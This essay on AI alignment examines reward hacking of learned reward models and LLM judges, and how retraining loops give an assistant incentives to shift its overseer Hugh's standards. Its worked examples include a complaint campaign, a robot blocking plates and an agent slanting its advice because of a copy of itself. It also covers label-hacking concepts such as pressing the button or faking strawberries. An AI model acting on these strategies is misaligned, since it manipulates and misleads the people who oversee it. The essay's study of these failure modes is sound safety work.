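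In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log(*pM*). Designers can use this rule to adjust the limit as they collect data, but they still have to estimate *p*.

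Representing uncertainty can change which plan the agent prefers, but only if the model assigns more uncertainty to some plans than to others. In the example with 100 plans, halving every score would correct the overestimate but leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose instead that one plan scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. By the same formula, their expected qualities are 1.5 and 1.6, so the agent should take the plan with the lower score. But the estimates of uncertainty also come from a model, and a wide search will find plans whose uncertainty that model underestimates.

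Designers can also train several reward models and distrust plans they disagree on. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same ratings from Hugh are likely to have some errors in common.

A stronger evaluator also helps. Within each model family Wang tested, training fooled the larger judge less, but by the end even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely between families, so size alone did not guarantee a reliable judge.

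Developers can retrain a judge on the exploits they discover. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the model learned to write only the opening phrase of a solution. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, accepted these phrases even though it had the correct answer to compare. Judges retrained on such cases became much harder to fool, but that result covers only a known trick. The tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiments also did well until an agent trained against it.

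Fresh ratings could correct errors that nobody anticipated. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model several times during training. If a policy travels a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. They had not tested this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Retraining the reward model this way also requires Hugh to return and rate the agent's latest work.

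## How influence over the real overseer returns

Hugh's new ratings keep the model of his judgement up to date, but he may give them after months of reading the assistant's letters and reports. If that reading has changed his standards, the next model will learn the changed ones. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises the question of what happens when the learned substitute for a human overseer diverges from the real one. Retraining brings the two back into agreement, but they would also agree if the assistant had shifted Hugh's judgement towards the model's.

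### The retraining loop

Suppose the company retrains its model of Hugh at the end of every month. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be today's model and *M*<sub>2</sub> the one that replaces it. The assistant's present action can affect its later scores along this path:

*A*<sub>1</sub> → Hugh's state of mind → his new ratings → *M*<sub>2</sub> → later scores

Both models would normally rate a month of careful replies to customers 7. But the assistant could spend this month filling its reports to Hugh with complaints about slow replies. *M*<sub>1</sub> would rate that month 4, but the complaints would lead Hugh to value speed, and the retrained model would rate each later month of quick replies 9. An agent that adds up its scores for this month and the next would get 14 from careful replies and 13 from complaining to Hugh, so it leaves him alone. If it counts one more month, the totals are 21 and 22,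 so it sends him the complaints.

An approval-directed agent that consults only *M*<sub>1</sub> compares 7 with 4. The company finished *M*<sub>1</sub> before the agent chose, so no action can change it. The agent's action may still affect *M*<sub>2</sub>, but the agent gains nothing from this because it does not maximize the scores from *M*<sub>2</sub>.

The incentive therefore returns when the agent counts scores from after the next retraining. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple worlds where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. The system adds up the ratings the person gives at each moment, which is roughly what a constantly retrained model would supply. If the long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the system plans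 far enough ahead. In the example, those averages are 9 and 7. The points lost during the first month don't matter in the long run, because the agent loses them only once.

An agent can influence a person without saying anything to them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the person gets a bonus for doing whichever job they prefer. Each time the person delivers an onion, their preference for that job moves halfway to the maximum. After three deliveries, a person who started out caring only about plates is seven-eighths of the way to caring only about onions. The bonus for each soup can reach 3 for a person who loves onions but only 1 for a person who loves plates. A robot that maximizes the person's reward can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and carries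 onions, and an auditor who read only the robot's messages would not notice.

Retraining may not reveal the influence either. In the earlier example, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives higher ratings to conspiracy theories. A model that matches his new ratings perfectly seems to have learned his wishes well. The designers therefore can't treat agreement with Hugh's latest ratings as proof that the assistant hasn't influenced him.

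The most direct way to keep an agent from regaining influence over the real overseer is to score each action only with the model already in place, and to keep later scores from reinforcing that action. Uninfluenceable learning and decoupled feedback can also help when their assumptions hold. Armstrong writes that using probability distributions over utility functions can fully solve the problem of agents manipulating what they learn to value, though he allows that this may be too restrictive.

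The company could also collect the new ratings from reviewers who have never dealt with the assistant. This would keep the effects of the assistant's long contact with Hugh out of *M*<sub>2</sub>, and comparing the two sets of ratings would roughly measure how far he had shifted. But these reviewers would know less about the company's work, and they would still have to read what the assistant wrote, so a sufficiently persuasive report could sway them too.

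None of this guarantees that Hugh stays the same. Suppose *M*<sub>1</sub> happens to score cheerful summaries highly. The assistant writes them to raise today's score, Hugh gets used to them, and *M*<sub>2</sub> learns to score them even higher. Hugh's standards drift, although the assistant had no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define incentives for influence broadly enough to include such side effects, as long as every optimal policy produces them.

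### When the label becomes the target

A model can learn the wrong thing from ratings even if nobody has influenced them. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the system judges success by camera images, it can fool itself by showing the camera a film of a bridge being built. Labelling such films as failures stops only the tricks the designers have thought of.

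Demski then considers a better design, in which the system first learns a model of the physical world purely by trying to predict it. The designers then train the classifier on states of that model instead of on images. Even if nobody had shown it a particular trick, such a system might reject the trick because it doesn't produce a bridge. If the system's model of physics changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

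But the labelling also took place in the physical world, so an accurate model of that world includes it. The classifier can then learn that building a bridge means producing one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building. Here is how the two hypotheses fare:

| Example | Label people gave it | "A bridge was built" predicts | "People labelled it a bridge" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
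| A real bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A film of a bridge | No | No | No |
| A fake that fooled the labeller | Yes | No | Yes |

The film is labelled as a negative example, and both hypotheses predict that label. The designers can't refute the second hypothesis with any example, because every example's label is the one people gave it. The two hypotheses differ only on examples that people labelled wrongly, and those labels fit the second hypothesis, which is the wrong one.

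Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, traces this to the chain of causes behind a label. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI system's camera, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The strawberry causes her to see it, which causes her to classify it, which causes her to press the button. A concept based on a later link in this chain can account for everything before that link, including errors that a concept based on the strawberry can't explain. If she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, nothing about strawberries explains the label, so the best predictor of the labels is whatever makes somebody press the button.

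A small error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a learner compares hypotheses by how probable they make the data, and 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The intended hypothesis, with an allowance for random errors 1% of the time, gives the labels a probability of

0.99<sup>990</sup> × 0.01<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−81</sup>.

A hypothesis that predicted every label, including the mistakes, would assign the whole set of labels a probability of 1. The intended hypothesis would have to start out about 2<sup>81</sup> times as probable to end up equally probable. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the factor would be about 2<sup>808</sup>. No real learner will predict every mistake, but where mistakes follow a pattern, more labels of the same quality make the pattern easier to find.

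A system that aims to get the button pressed has a reason to influence the person who presses it. It could make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, or build a small robot to press the button. In the company, the same mistake occurs if the model has learned to predict whatever somebody enters as Hugh's rating. When it evaluates a plan to pressure Hugh, it predicts the 10 he would enter afterwards. The designers meant to install a modelled overseer, but the agent again chooses actions for their effect on the real one.

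The mistake may stay hidden at first, because a system that understands strawberries but not people can't form a concept based on the labeller's psychology. Yudkowsky points out that this better-fitting concept may become available only when the system is already powerful. Even if the system understands perfectly what Hugh meant, training still has to make that meaning, rather than the entry in the ratings database, determine its actions.

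### Worlds in which nobody labels anything

The invented cases that Demski would have people classify can help here. Suppose that in one of them a river floods, the survivors build a bridge, and nobody in that world ever labels anything. People say that the story contains a bridge. The hypothesis that a bridge is whatever the people in that world labelled as one implies that it doesn't, so the case separates that hypothesis from the correct one, which no ordinary example could do.

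However, real people still have to answer the question. A system could adopt the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people call a bridge when the designers ask them, including when the question is about a story. This hypothesis fits both the old answers and the new ones. Imaginary cases therefore rule out the cruder versions of the labelling hypothesis, but not every version.

The other part of Demski's proposal, in which people judge the system's hypotheses and the system tries to predict their verdicts, could deal with the rest. If the system could explain to people that it equated bridges with their answers, anyone could reject that idea at once. Demski is unsure how the procedure should work. Errors like this seem to Demski to require a change in how the system gets its feedback, though Demski is also drawn to the idea that explaining the mistake to the system should be enough.

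Letting the system test the hypotheses itself would make matters worse. Suppose it is trying to determine whether the label depends on strawberries or on the button. The obvious experiment, which Yudkowsky describes, is to press the button when there is no strawberry. The system then receives a positive label, which confirms the wrong hypothesis. A sufficiently capable system should therefore ask people such questions in words or describe hypothetical cases to them, instead of acting and observing the result.

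Yudkowsky also considers a conservative system that stays close to the examples it has seen. If people bought every strawberry in training from one supermarket, the system buys the same brand there. Such a system has few chances to fool anyone, but it also has little freedom to find a better way of doing the job.

A more ambitious remedy would forbid the learned concept from depending on the labeller or the button. The system might get round this by attributing very complicated properties to the strawberry that together describe what the labeller would believe. Yudkowsky thinks a limit on the concept's complexity, or a rule that keeps everything about the labeller in one part of the model, might prevent this. He suggests trying it in a toy world where a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the system can learn to press the button. The problem doesn't seem impossible to him, but a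 concept that depends on the labeller or the button would still fit the data better.

### Would a predictor misjudge approval so badly?

Christiano has argued that an agent guided by a person's approval can work even if its model of that person is rather poor. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. He pictures the correct interpretation of human wishes at the centre of a large crater. An agent that lands anywhere inside the crater will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will lead it towards the correct interpretation.

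Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might instead model people as approving of whatever maximizes expected utility, with values, prior beliefs and a decision theory that differ slightly from theirs. It could then predict that people would approve of an unfamiliar, irreversible action, such as killing its users. This mistake comes from replacing human judgement with a simplified theory of it, whereas a model that learns to predict labels follows what people enter too closely.

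Christiano was unconvinced because such a prediction would be plainly wrong, and comically so to a human. He conceded that the real question is how much it looks that way only because humans are good at predicting humans. Ryan Carey added that the crater may well exist for the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, but that an agent searching for the best action can end up far outside that range.

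Christiano's reply is convincing about murder but less so about influence. People approve of a good deal of persuasion, including advertising, coaching and tactful omissions, and they disagree about where it becomes manipulation. A model could misplace this line without looking absurd, since it could rate the assistant's campaign about slow replies as acceptable and still predict nearly all of Hugh's other ratings correctly. The campaign would then have changed Hugh's answers, making them a poor guide to the centre of the crater.

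### A copy of the agent in the imagined society

Designers could try to avoid all this by aiming at a judgement that no action can reach. Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers goals that describe how to find out what is good instead of listing it. *Indirect decision theory* gives an example, in which the utility of a possible world *w* is

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

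The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)]. The reflection is hypothetical, so the agent can't flatter, bribe or threaten the people doing it. A causal influence diagram would have no path from the agent's action to their conclusion.

In the essay preceding *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes how influence can return even here. The agent doesn't know what the idealized people would conclude. During a long period of reflection, they might well build AI systems to help them, and one could be a copy of the agent. The copy's advice would then affect the conclusion that defines the agent's goal. Since the copy reasons as the agent does, the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy would do.

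Suppose the reflection ends in either an easy standard, under which the assistant can score 9, or a demanding one, under which it can score 6. The assistant is deciding whether to give the real Hugh honest advice or advice that favours easy goals. Slanted advice harms the company's work, which lowers the score by 1 point under either standard. The assistant thinks the chance of the easy standard is 20% if it gives honest advice, because the copy would probably be honest too, and 90% if it slants its advice.

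- honest advice: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6
- slanted advice: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 7.7

So the assistant slants its advice to the real Hugh, even though his opinion doesn't affect its score and he has no contact with the imagined society. It misleads him because an agent that misleads its overseer probably has copies that do the same.

The incentive disappears if the assistant treats the conclusion as fixed while it compares its options. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the easy standard. Honest advice is worth 6 + 3*p* and slanted advice 5 + 3*p*, so honest advice is worth 1 point more whatever *p* is. This resembles causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they would cause. Advice to the real Hugh causes nothing in a hypothetical society, so a causal decision theorist ignores what the advice reveals about the copy.

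Ignoring such correlations can leave agents worse off in other situations. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they follow causal decision theory, both defect. If each instead treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, both might cooperate and end up better off. Designers might want an agent that ignores correlations with its own objective but acts on others, and they would have to define exactly which correlations it should ignore.

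The formula doesn't settle this, because it doesn't define "do(*a*)". *Indirect decision theory* raises the question and argues that people can leave it to AI to understand decision theory. Leaving it to AI is uncomfortable here, because the answer determines whether the agent has a reason to influence its own objective. If the idealized society has to supply the answer, the copy may influence that answer too.

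The problem arises only if the agent doesn't know the content of its objective, the process of reflection includes something like the agent, and the agent treats its own choice as evidence about that process. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent it. The designers could stipulate that the hypothetical people have no AI advisers, but Christiano's approval-directed agents are supposed to become more capable because Hugh consults them while he rates their actions. If Hugh also consults the agent in the imagined case, that case includes a copy of it.

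### What long reflection does to the overseer

The hypothetical overseer may change even if no agent tries to influence him. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restriction, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Two years later he called the reflection it required "truly outlandish" and thought that his worry about long thought changing a person's priorities applied especially to it. If the hypothetical Hugh decided that his world was a simulation, he might stop caring whether the real company's backups worked. An agent that correctly predicted his conclusion would then serve priorities that the real Hugh does not have. Christiano considers a few hours of imagined thought safer, and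 this shorter period would also give a copy of the assistant less time to sway the hypothetical Hugh.

The result of a long reflection may also depend on accidents, such as which argument somebody heard first. Designers could have the agent consider many courses of reflection instead of one, and let the people in each judge whether the others were legitimate. A course in which an AI system had taken over the discussion would then count for little. This would help if a few courses went wrong, but not if similar copies of the agent had swayed the people in most of them.

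Philosophers have long tried to define a judge whose opinion would need no correction. Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Brandt's account of an ideal observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth's, which requires the observer to know and perceive everything. Carroll and colleagues argue that no real person can reach such a state, and that nobody has a scalable way to recover an ideal observer's verdicts from ordinary, biased feedback. Since the company can't consult an ideal Hugh, it has to ask the real Hugh to check its model of him, and he has been reading the assistant's reports.
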